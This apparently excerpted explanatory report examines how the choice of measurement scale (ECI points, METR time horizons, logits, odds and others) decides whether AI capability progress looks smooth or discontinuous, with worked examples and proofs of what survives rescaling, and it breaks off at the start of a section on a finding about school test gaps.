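# How the choice of scale decides whether AI progress looks smooth or sudden

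## How a jump in AI capability is measured

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists the three models' scores as 125.8, 142.3 and 150.0, which lie close to a straight line when plotted against time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes about half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the same models' time horizons as 4 minutes, 40 minutes and 3 hours, which is a steep exponential increase.

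The two pictures differ because they use different units, though their release dates and ranking are the same. AI capability (roughly, how hard a task a system can do and how reliably) has no natural unit, so researchers invent scales for it, and progress that looks steady on one scale can look explosive on another. This complicates an old argument over whether capability will grow smoothly or in sudden jumps. In that argument, a jump is an advance far beyond what the earlier trend would have led people to expect, so whether an advance counts as one depends on the scale.

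In this case a rough conversion between the scales exists. When Epoch AI launched ECI, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Going from 4 to 40 minutes takes about 3.3 doublings, which should correspond to 16.6 points, and the actual gain was 16.5. The step from o1 to GPT-5 fits less well: a 4.5-fold rise in the horizon should correspond to nearly 11 points, but the gain in the table is 7.7.

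### Scores, indices and frontier series

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right. The score has a floor and a ceiling, and near either one, models of different ability can get similar scores. Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years before the best models score near its ceiling, so no single benchmark covers the whole period from GPT-4 to the present.

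A capability index gives each model one number, usually combined from many benchmark scores, so that old and new models can share a scale even if they have few tests in common. To produce one such index, ECI, Epoch AI fits a single statistical model to all the results and requires at least four benchmarks per AI model. A model's value can shift slightly when other models' results are added. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a time horizon instead. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers pay skilled people to do more than a hundred software tasks, then fit a curve for each AI model that relates its success rate to the human completion time. The time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

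Both numbers are noisy estimates. The range around GPT-4's ECI score, similar to a 95% confidence interval, runs from 114.6 to 132.7. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Lee gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. METR now marks estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a November update by METR staff, includes the claim that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Better data would reduce this noise, but no amount of data would settle whether to use ECI points or hours as the scale.

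People who study trends usually include only the models that set a new best score when they were released, which may be called the frontier series. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes this as the default in earlier work at both Epoch AI and METR. On ECI, GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus narrowly beat it with 126.6 in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best-known models of that summer, is not in the series because it did not beat the 132.3 that Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored four weeks earlier. Under this rule, more frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also ran its analysis on a daily series, with values interpolated between records, and its broad conclusions held.

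### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The vocabulary for describing what conclusions such numbers can support comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, using a loudness scale as its test case, and ended as divided as it began. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped devise that scale. His reply, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to a rule, and argued that different rules give different kinds of scale. The kind of scale depends on how far its numbers can be changed and still serve every purpose they served before.

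On an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of mineral hardness, only the order of the scores has meaning. The scale therefore remains equally valid under any monotone transformation, which can change the gaps between scores but keeps them in the same order. Squaring positive numbers and taking their logarithms are both monotone transformations.

Suppose three pupils get 40, 60 and 80 on one exam paper, and 20, 30 and 65 on a harder paper covering the same syllabus. Their order is the same on both, but the middle pupil is halfway between the other two on the first paper and much closer to the weakest on the second. The teacher can't tell from the marks alone which paper got the distances right. A later table of Stevens's, reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, lists raw scores as ordinal. It lists standard scores, which express a result relative to the average and spread of a group,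 under interval scales, with a question mark.

On an interval scale, differences between values are also meaningful. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit, so steps that are equal in one unit are equal in the other. The conversion is a linear rescaling (x′ = ax + b), which multiplies every value by a positive constant and adds another constant. It does not preserve ratios, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Ratios are meaningful only on a ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, which has a true zero and can be rescaled only by multiplying by a positive constant.

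Linear rescalings with a positive multiplier are only some of the monotone transformations, and the trouble over jumps comes from the nonlinear ones. ECI's unit and zero are conventional. Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed his scale at the freezing and boiling points of water, and it could have picked 0 and 1 instead. So it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI does hold that differences on ECI have meaning, so that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. This means treating ECI as an interval scale, which is a much stronger claim than that it ranks models correctly.

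Stevens added that only ratio scales properly allow logarithms, because a number's logarithm depends on where zero lies, and on an interval scale the position of zero is arbitrary. Time horizons can be put on a logarithmic scale because they are measured in human working time, which has a true zero, so 40 minutes is ten times as long as 4 minutes. But this does not settle whether equal ratios of working time are equal amounts of AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

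Statisticians have long had reservations about Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who use it, recently to design statistical software, have ignored both the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself was less strict than some of his followers. He conceded that psychologists who average ordinal scores often get fruitful results, and asked only for caution about the conclusions. This report uses his scheme only to ask whether a claim that one advance was larger than another still holds after a given change of scale, which doesn't depend on what software should permit.

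### Years of progress

The usual way to measure the size of a jump is to convert it into time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for its bearing on AI, set out a procedure for this in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*.

The researcher starts by choosing a metric. For the cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, this could be the amount one worker gins in a day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, or even the number of injuries to workers. The next step is to collect the best known value at each date and to decide, for each new record, what the trend had been until then: its shape, linear or exponential, and the year in which it began. The past rate is the average pace between the first and last points of that stretch (AI Impacts doesn't fit a line through all of them). The researcher then divides the new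 advance by the past rate, which gives the years of progress it contains, and subtracts the years that actually passed. What is left is the discontinuity size:

discontinuity size = (new record − old record) ÷ past rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years since the last record leaves a 95-year discontinuity. The subtraction keeps a catch-up after a long stall from counting as a jump. If a century passes with no new record and the next record then adds a century's worth of expected progress, the discontinuity is zero.

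AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It labels a discontinuity "robust" when a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier record is sparse or irregular, any trend line through it is a guess, so a new point that misses the line is not very surprising.

Measuring a jump takes a lot of judgment, and the choice that matters most for scale is the shape of the trend. AI Impacts treats a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, calls it linear if it doesn't curve upward, and leans toward exponential when in doubt. The logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity grows linearly, so researchers measure an advance against an exponential trend by taking logarithms of the metric and then applying the linear method. A researcher who picks the shape of the trend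 has therefore picked a scale, often without describing it that way.

The 600-to-800 example shows this if we add an invented earlier record of 100 units, set 250 years before the record reached 600. Average growth over that period is again two units a year, so the new machine is still 95 years ahead of a linear trend. On an exponential trend, growth from 100 to 600 is about 0.7% a year. The step from 600 to 800 equals 40 years of that growth, and the discontinuity shrinks to 35 years. Other trend shapes can change the result even more. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts the steamship Great Eastern some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

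The same sums for GPT-5, with the stretch from GPT-4 to o1 as the past trend and 0.64 years between o1 and GPT-5, come out like this:

| Scale and trend | Pace, GPT-4 to o1 | Gain, o1 to GPT-5 | Years of progress | Discontinuity size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, linear | 9.3 points a year | 7.7 points | 0.8 | 0.2 years |
| Time horizon, linear | 20 minutes a year | 140 minutes | 6.9 | 6.2 years |
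| Time horizon, exponential | tenfold in 1.76 years | 4.5-fold | 1.2 | 0.5 years |

The trend here rests on two earlier points, the fewest AI Impacts accepts, and Lee's horizons are round numbers, so the decimals aren't very reliable. But rounding doesn't explain the spread. METR would reject the middle row, because it compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. That is a good reason to prefer the bottom row if progress is measured in hours, but it doesn't justify choosing hours as the scale.

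None of the three figures comes near ten years, and it seems unlikely that any could on ECI. At the pace in the top row, a ten-year discontinuity at GPT-5's release would have needed a gain of about 100 points. Only 72 points separate Dolly 2.0, a small open model from 2023, from Gemini 3 Pro, the leader in Epoch AI's table. AI Impacts set its thresholds for bridges and ships, whose records go back decades or centuries, so applying them to an index that covers only a few years almost guarantees finding no jumps.

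### What depends on the answer

AI Impacts collected its cases to estimate a base rate for large jumps in technology. If such jumps are rare, a forecaster should start out doubtful that AI will produce one, then adjust for whatever is special about AI. The group found ten events that caused a large and robust discontinuity in at least one metric. It warns that its frequencies are at best a loose upper bound, because it went looking for jumps. Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on whether someone models past progress as linear or exponential, so the base rate depends on that choice too.

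AI developers have begun to tie safety decisions to the measured speed of AI progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors) describes a threshold that the AI company Anthropic has set for itself, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

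METR then spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published with much of the evidence redacted at Anthropic's request. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central measurement is a slope ratio, the slope of a trend after a chosen date divided by its slope before. On Anthropic's own version of ECI, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's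 early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that, on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company had already passed its line for dramatic acceleration.

A years-of-progress measure, such as "two years of progress in one", has a definite meaning only once the scale is chosen. On an ECI-like index, steady progress gives a ratio of 1 between one year's gain and the previous year's, and a ratio of 2 is striking. Measured in hours, a time horizon that doubled steadily every six months would gain four times as much each year as it had the year before, so a company using that scale would pass the "two years in one" threshold every year.

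## What rescaling can and cannot change

How a change of scale affects a jump is a mathematical question, so people can agree on the answer even if they disagree about the right scale for AI capability. The proofs are short, and most need only school algebra.

### Changing the unit and the zero

A years-of-progress figure depends on four numbers. Call the score at the start of the trend a, the last record before the advance b and the new record c, and let T be the number of years the trend took to rise from a to b. The past rate is then (b − a) ÷ T, so

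years of progress = T × (c − b) ÷ (b − a)

T comes from the calendar, so the scale affects the years of progress only through a ratio of two differences between scores. A linear rescaling from x to kx + m leaves the years of progress unchanged, because m cancels when one score is subtracted from another and k cancels when one difference is divided by another. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, treat unchanged ratios of differences as the mark of an interval scale.

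Linear rescalings are also the only monotone transformations that preserve years of progress for every possible series. Suppose that a transformation f does preserve them. Then for any three scores a < b < c,

(f(c) − f(b)) ÷ (f(b) − f(a)) = (c − b) ÷ (b − a)

Adding 1 to both sides and turning both fractions upside down gives

(f(b) − f(a)) ÷ (f(c) − f(a)) = (b − a) ÷ (c − a)

Now hold a and c still and let b take every value between them. The equation forces f(b) to rise in a straight line from f(a) to f(c). Since a and c can lie as far apart as the scale allows, f is a straight line everywhere, which makes it a linear rescaling. (The proof needs "every possible series", because a nonlinear transformation can leave one particular series alone by luck.)

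Stevens offered a quick test of the same property. If a scale still does its job after someone squares or cubes every value, it isn't even an interval scale. The invented record from earlier stood at 100 units, reached 600 after 250 years and then rose to 800. That last advance equals 100 years of linear progress on the original scale, but 200 years after squaring. Measuring an advance in years of progress therefore requires at least an interval scale.

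If the trend is exponential, the method applies to the logarithms of the scores, and the ratio of differences becomes ln(c/b) ÷ ln(b/a). A change of unit still cancels, but adding a constant changes the ratio. In the same example, the advance from 600 to 800 equals 40 years of exponential progress. Adding 1,000 units to every record raises that to 79 years, and subtracting 99 instead lowers it to 13.5.

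A logarithmic scale depends on where zero is. Ship tonnage and working hours have a natural zero, but the zero of ECI is a convention. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet were set at 0 and GPT-5 at 1, GPT-4 would score −0.21, which has no real logarithm. A doubling time for ECI is therefore meaningless. AI Impacts prefers exponential trends in doubtful cases, which is reasonable for tonnages but risky for indices like ECI.

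### The stretch ratio

A nonlinear transformation does change years of progress, by a factor that anyone can work out from the three scores. After a transformation f, the formula becomes T × (f(c) − f(b)) ÷ (f(b) − f(a)). Dividing this by the original formula leaves the stretch ratio:

stretch ratio = [(f(c) − f(b)) ÷ (c − b)] ÷ [(f(b) − f(a)) ÷ (b − a)]

The left-hand bracket is the average number of new units per old unit across the jump. The right-hand bracket is the same average across the earlier trend. In the squaring example, one old unit becomes an average of 1,400 new units between 600 and 800, but 700 between 100 and 600. The stretch ratio is therefore 2, so the years of progress double.

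The identity is exact only because the past rate is calculated from the first and last scores in the trend. If the rate came from a fitted line, the factor would depend on the scores in between.

Whether a jump grows or shrinks depends on which way the transformation bends. Squares and exponentials get steeper as scores rise, so they enlarge every jump above an earlier trend. Logarithms and square roots get flatter, so they shrink every such jump. The logit gets flatter up to a score of 50% and steeper after that, so it shrinks jumps in a series wholly below 50% and enlarges jumps in a series wholly above it.

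For GPT-5, switching from the logarithm of the time horizon to the horizon in minutes has a stretch ratio of just under 6. That ratio accounts for the whole difference between the 1.2 years of progress GPT-5 represents on an exponential trend and the 6.9 years it represents on a linear one.

Discontinuity sizes don't scale as neatly, because rescaling doesn't change how many years passed between records. A model that came out one year after the last record and was exactly on trend contains one year of progress, so its discontinuity size is zero. Turning it into a ten-year discontinuity takes a stretch ratio of 11. That is a large ratio, but a familiar scale in the next example comes close to it.

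### Five scores on six scales

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 50% in one year and 60, 70, 80 and 95% in the next four. The score rose 10 points a year until it reached 80%, so on the raw scale the final 15-point jump equals 1.5 years of progress at that rate.

The other five scales are common ways to rewrite a score p. The odds are p ÷ (1 − p), the number of successes per failure, and the logit is their logarithm. Log accuracy is ln p. Minus log error is −ln(1 − p), which rises by the same amount each time the error rate halves. The percentile scale replaces each score with the percentage of people who score below it, assuming that human scores on the same test are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10.

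| Scale | The five yearly scores | Years of progress in the last year | Stretch ratio from the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human percentile | 2.3, 15.9, 50, 84.1, 99.4 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| Log accuracy | −0.69, −0.51, −0.36, −0.22, −0.05 | 1.1 | 0.73 |
| Raw score (%) | 50, 60, 70, 80, 95 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Logit | 0, 0.41, 0.85, 1.39, 2.94 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Minus log error | 0.69, 0.92, 1.20, 1.61, 3.00 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
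| Odds | 1, 1.5, 2.33, 4, 19 | 15 | 10 |

Subtracting the year that passed gives discontinuity sizes from −0.4 to 14 years, depending on the scale. Progress in the last year slowed on the percentile scale, but on the odds scale it was a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

Each of these scales is a reasonable choice. Logits come from the standard statistical model of tests, logarithms suit quantities that grow by multiplication, and percentiles compare a model with people. Their figures differ because they measure different things. In the last year accuracy rose by less than a fifth, while the error rate fell by a factor of 4, after falling by a factor of 2.5 over the previous three years. Log accuracy therefore gives 1.1 years and minus log error gives 4.5, though both are logarithms computed from the same marks. The logit is the sum of the two, since ln(p ÷ (1 − p))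 = ln p − ln(1 − p), so its figure must fall between theirs. Percentiles give the smallest figure because 82% of people score between 50 and 80, and only 15% between 80 and 95.

The 15-year figure on the odds scale is the easiest to dispute, because the odds were already curving upward before the last year. A researcher who followed AI Impacts would probably treat that trend as exponential, which would reduce the figure to 3.4 years, the same as on the logit scale, since the logit is the logarithm of the odds. Minus log error also curves upward, and an exponential trend there would cut its figure from 4.5 years to 2.2. The figures would still range from 0.6 to 3.4 years.

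Reporting one row of such a table as a plain fact makes a claim that is not "meaningful" in the sense used in *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025), because its truth can vary with the choice of scale. Here, the claim "the last year brought more than a year's progress" is false on percentiles and true on the other five scales. Pedersen and colleagues give the example of a published finding that cash recipients in poorer countries gained three times more happiness than recipients in richer ones. They object that this presumes a ratio scale for happiness. That seems slightly too strict, because comparing two gains needs only an interval scale, just as years of progress do. But they also find no evidence that the many measures of happiness in use are linear rescalings of one another, which is enough to undermine the claim.

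### Scales made to order

The table used only scales with simple formulas. With no limit on the choice, a monotone transformation can turn any record into a straight line or make it jump at any chosen point.

A monotone transformation can turn any frontier series into a straight line. Each model in the series beat the last, so higher scores have later release dates. Replacing each record score with its release date, and interpolating linearly between records, therefore keeps the scores in order. On the new scale, capability rises by exactly one unit a year. Each advance contains exactly as many years of progress as passed since the previous one, so every discontinuity size is zero.

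Rescaling can create a jump just as easily. If a record has at least two others before it, adding J units to its new value and to the values of all later records gives that advance a discontinuity of J years. For example, relabelling the five benchmark scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 95 as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes progress perfectly steady, while relabelling them as 0, 1, 12, 13 and 14 produces a ten-year discontinuity at 70%. Requiring the transformation to be smooth wouldn't prevent this, because a smooth curve can pass through the same five points.

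Rescaling is limited because the same transformation must apply to every model on the index. A scale that straightens one developer's record therefore also determines the shape of its rivals' records. Suppose that developer A's best model reached 50, 60 and 70% at intervals of a year, and that developer B later went from 50 to 60% in three months but needed nine months to go from 60 to 70%. On a scale that makes A's progress steady, B's progress slows sharply, so no scale makes both records straight.

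Economists face the same problem when they estimate a policy's effect by comparing the change in a group it affected with the change in a group it didn't. This method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy both groups would have changed by the same amount. If one group earns £10 an hour and the other £20, equal rises in pounds are unequal rises in percentage terms, so the assumption can hold for wages and fail for the logarithm of wages. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when it holds under every strictly monotone transformation of the outcome. In essence, the population must split into a part that got the policy as if by lottery and a part whose outcomes, without the policy, would have kept the same distribution over time. Otherwise, the assumption can hold on some scales but not on all of them.

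### What holds on every scale

Some comparisons do hold under every continuous, strictly increasing transformation. The plainest are the order of the models and their release dates. From these it follows that the length of a model's lead also survives, so GPT-4's run of almost a year at the top of ECI is the same on any rescaling of ECI. (A different index might rank the models differently, but that would be a change of measurement and not of scale.)

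Rescaling can change both the size of a lead and whether it is growing. Suppose one developer scores 40% when its rival scores 20%, and a year later they score 80% and 50%. The lead grew from 20 points to 30, but it shrank on a log scale, because the leader's score fell from 2 times its rival's to 1.6 times. Psychologists know this as a problem of interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. As *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains, some monotone transformation can remove any interaction whose lines don't cross on a graph. If the lines do cross, no monotone transformation can remove the interaction, because it affects the order of the values. So if one developer overtakes the other, it does so on every scale.

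Durations are more useful. In the early 1980s the psychologists Slamecka and McElree taught people verbal material to two levels of proficiency and tested them after delays of up to five days. The gap in scores between the two groups stayed about the same at every delay, so they concluded that how fast people forget doesn't depend on how well they learned. Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, objected that this conclusion depended on the scale. He imagined two lumps of the same radioactive material, one of 20 units and one of 10. The difference in their weights shrinks as they decay, so the same reasoning would make decay depend on the size of the lump. Yet after 0.69 days the larger lump is physically identical to the smaller one at the start, so its decay curve is the smaller lump's curve shifted 0.69 days later.

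So Loftus asked how long memory took to fall from one given level to another. In an experiment from 1929, people had practised a list either one and a half times or twice as much as they needed to learn it. The group with less practice took 3.0 days to drop from 4.65 remembered items to 2.05, and the group with more practice took 4.1 days, so it forgot more slowly. Loftus found the same pattern in four other studies, including one of Slamecka and McElree's own experiments. The conclusion holds for any measure of memory that rises and falls with the number of items remembered.

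If a score first reaches level L on a certain day, the transformed score first reaches f(L) on the same day. So if one developer's models took 24 months to go from 50% to 70% and a rival's models later took 12 months, the rival crossed that range twice as fast on every scale.

Loftus acknowledged that the method is hard to use near a floor or a ceiling, where curves flatten and a small error in the score becomes a large error in the date. The method also assumes that equal scores mean equal states. He doubted that this always holds for memory, because someone who learned by forming images and someone who learned by repetition may remember the same number of items in different ways. The same doubt applies to AI models, since two of them can score 70% by solving different tasks.

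He also had to interpolate between data points, which makes the crossing dates depend on the scale again. A line between two releases that is straight on the raw score is curved on the logit, so linear interpolation on each scale gives a different day for crossing 60%. Stevens called linear interpolation on an ordinal scale "wholly out of bounds", because nobody knows whether such a scale is linear. A safer rule is to count a level as crossed on the day of the first release at or above it. This gives the same dates on every scale, though they are coarser.

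A continuous, strictly increasing transformation also preserves true gaps in a curve. Suppose capability depends on a quantity that can vary continuously, such as the amount of computation in a training run, and that at one point capability jumps from 40 to 60, however small the increase in computation. The transformation sends 40 and 60 to different values, so the jump remains, although its size may change. The transformation also cannot create a gap in an unbroken curve, because a continuous function of a continuous function is continuous.

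Such a gap is hard to observe. Every new record over time is a step because developers release models one at a time. An experiment with a finite number of training runs can show a steep rise between two neighbouring runs, but it can't rule out that runs between them would give intermediate results.

Common ways of marking tests also break the conditions of the proof. If a benchmark counts a task as solved only when a model gets it right more than half the time, a rise in the success rate from 49% to 51% changes the score from 0 to 1, and a smooth improvement looks like a leap. A ceiling on scores can instead hide a difference in ability. Two models of very different ability both score 100% if they answer everything correctly, and no rescaling of those scores can recover the difference between them.

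Rescaling can, however, change the shape of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the example of chess. A player's Elo rating is a logarithm of their underlying strength, and two players' strengths determine the odds that one beats the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore roughly exponentially in strength. Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

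Ord found one feature of runaway growth that many changes of scale preserve. In some models of AI that builds its own successors, capability rises past every finite level before a certain date. If capability does this on one measure, its logarithm does too, by the same date. The same holds for any two measures where unlimited growth in one implies unlimited growth in the other. But growth that is merely faster than exponential on one scale may not be on another, since the logarithm of a quantity can grow much more slowly than the quantity itself.

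Rescaling can even remove an infinity, if the new measure has a ceiling. Suppose a system's error rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero on some date. Its mean time between failures is proportional to one divided by the error rate, so it grows without limit as that date approaches. Its reliability climbs steadily and reaches 100% on the same date. Ord calls this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes only from the way of measuring. He notes that the time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. An infinite horizon would therefore mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's suite, but the model could still fall short of a human in other ways.

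### Slopes on either side of a corner

Claims that AI progress has sped up usually compare the pace before and after some date. Only a narrow part of such a claim still holds when the scale changes.

If an index rises by 2 points a year until it reaches 100, and by 4 points a year after that, its graph has a corner at 100 with a slope ratio of 2. Suppose the index is rescaled by a smooth function f whose slope at 100 is positive. By the chain rule, the slopes just before and just after the corner become 2f′(100) and 4f′(100). The factor f′(100) is the same in both because both slopes are taken at the same score, so the ratio is still 2.

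Rescaling changes the slope ratio more as the windows on either side of the corner get longer, because the two windows cover different scores. Suppose the new scale doubles with every 5 points of the index, which is roughly how time horizons relate to ECI. The slope ratio is then 2.07 with one-month windows, 3.1 with one-year windows and 20 with five-year windows. Rescaling multiplies the slope ratio over a window by the stretch ratio, as it does years of progress.

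Rescaling can change curvature even at a single point. If x is the score and f is the rescaling, the second derivative of f(x) with respect to time is f″(x) × (x′)² + f′(x) × x″. For steady progress x″ is zero, but the first term is not zero wherever f is curved. A straight line on ECI therefore becomes an accelerating curve when the same models are measured in minutes of working time. So a claim that progress is gradually speeding up depends more on the scale than a claim that the pace changed suddenly on a given date.

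The result about corners is hard to use in practice. A one-month window may contain one new record or none, and measurement error can easily hide the slope. Researchers use longer windows to get a steadier estimate, but the choice of scale then matters more. METR's slope ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic's index compares averages over months, so the exact result doesn't cover it, though a moderate change of scale may not move it far. The proof also assumes that the transformation has no corner at the same score. A transformation that does have one there can turn a slope ratio of 2 into any positive number, and with only a few data points, a smooth curve that bends sharply at that score would look much the same.

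### Levels that no model had reached

A comparison of speed holds on every scale only if it compares the times taken to cross the same range of scores. Researchers can therefore say on any scale whether a follower crossed a range in less time than the leader did. They can't make this comparison for a frontier model, which is by definition the first to pass the old record. When the best score in the invented benchmark rose from 80 to 95%, nobody had crossed that range before, so there was no earlier time to compare with.

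Measuring a gain in years of progress fills this gap by comparing the new range with an older one, here 80 to 95% with 50 to 80%. Evidence about the older range can't settle that comparison. Even if researchers knew the right scale values for 50% and 80%, f(a) and f(b), the value for 95%, f(c), could still be any number above f(b), so the gain could equal any positive number of years. Later systems' progress through the new range doesn't settle it either. If a rival takes six months to go from 80 to 95%, that shows it was faster than the leader over that range, but not how the range compares with the one below it.

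According to Suppes and Zinnes, an interval scale needs facts about the differences themselves, such as a listener's judgements that two notes are further apart in pitch than two others. They insist that once someone has specified such facts, whether an interval scale exists is a mathematical question and doesn't depend on the experimenter's wishes. People disagree about which facts could serve this purpose for AI models, but order and dates alone can't. Anyone who calls a frontier model's advance large or small must therefore rely on a scale that extends beyond the old record.

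## The view that only the order and dates of models carry information

One response to this difficulty is to stop calling advances large or small. On the ordinalist view, capability measures show which of two models is better and release dates show how long the better one took to arrive, but no existing measure shows how much better it is. Lewis (2026) comes close to this view in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Judging whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires an interval scale, and Lewis argues that no current measure provides one.

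### From marks to ability

Judging ability from a test takes two inferences, one from the marks to skill at answering questions like those on the test, and another from that skill to what people wanted to know, such as how good someone is at maths. On Lewis's account, the order of pupils is preserved through both inferences as long as each link is a positive correlation, so a pupil with more marks is probably better at maths. Distances between pupils are preserved only if each link is close to a law, which hardly anyone would claim for exam marks.

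Sometimes both links are close enough. We can say that someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a time over a short distance is nearly what people mean by speed. Footballing ability is harder to measure, because a stopwatch records a player's running speed very well but ability isn't proportional to running speed. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times as fast as a typical professional, yet the best players' earnings and trophies can exceed other professionals' by orders of magnitude. Lewis leaves open whether the best players are only slightly better and tournaments magnify the difference, or whether they are vastly better in ways that nobody can measure.

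AI benchmarks have the same problem at the second step, and the distortion can go in either direction. Software that flies an aircraft is useless until it almost never makes a mistake, so nearly all of its value comes from the last fraction of a percent of reliability. A system that proposes scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even if it rarely succeeded, and further gains would matter less. A ten-point rise on a benchmark could therefore be a trivial or an enormous improvement, depending on the job and where the rise began.

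The stretch ratios of the two steps multiply. If the first step doubles the size of a jump relative to the earlier trend and the second triples it, the jump ends up six times as large. A better benchmark can correct only the first ratio. Lewis also objects to the curve that ECI assumes, to time horizons and to the apparent acceleration of 2024, but the two-step argument does not depend on these objections.

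### Ability without an assumed curve

Item response theory, the standard statistical theory of tests, gives each person an ability and each question a curve relating ability to the chance of a right answer. ECI applies this theory to AI, with models in place of people and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Most versions of the theory assume the shape of the curve, usually logistic, and that shape determines the distances between abilities. Psychologists also have a way of analysing tests that makes almost no assumptions beyond order.

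Mokken scaling drops this assumption. It still assumes that all the answers depend on a single ability, and that higher ability never lowers the chance of getting a question right. But the curve relating ability to that chance can otherwise have any shape, and can differ from question to question.

Suppose models A, B and C score 20, 50 and 60% on one benchmark, and 10, 15 and 70% on another. If their abilities are 1, 2 and 3, a rising curve of score against ability can pass through all three scores on each benchmark. If their abilities are 1, 2 and 10 instead, the curves stretch to the right but fit the scores equally well. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, give the general result, which goes back to the psychometrician Frederic Lord in 1975. A researcher can replace ability with any strictly increasing function of it, adjust the curves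 to match, and fit the data exactly as well. The data therefore determine only the order of the models' abilities.

Benchmark results can still contradict a Mokken scale. If model A clearly beat model B on one benchmark and clearly lost to it on another, no single order of ability would fit both results. Some conflict like this is normal, since some AI models are stronger at coding and others at tasks with images. The order of two closely matched models can therefore depend on which benchmarks an index includes, so even an ordinalist should trust the order only when the models are further apart.

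Lewis also reports a puzzle from the psychologist Joel Michell, a critic of his field's claims to measure quantities. If every question on a test had a sharp threshold, so that everyone above a certain ability got it right and everyone below got it wrong, the test could only rank people. Someone who passed the ten easiest questions would rank above someone who passed nine, but the results wouldn't show how far apart the thresholds were. Distances on a fitted scale therefore depend on inconsistency, such as weaker models sometimes getting right what stronger ones get wrong. It seems suspicious that an interval scale should disappear as the test becomes perfect. Lewis's possible answer is that questions with a gradual curve may carry more information than questions with a threshold. That holds only if the inconsistency reflects something about ability and isn't just noise.

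### What rescaling did to a finding about schools

In education research, an important finding has already changed with the scale. The economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt found that black children in the United States started kindergarten only modestly behind white children in reading, then fell much further behind in the first years of school. This challenged the accepted view that a large gap opens in early childhood.

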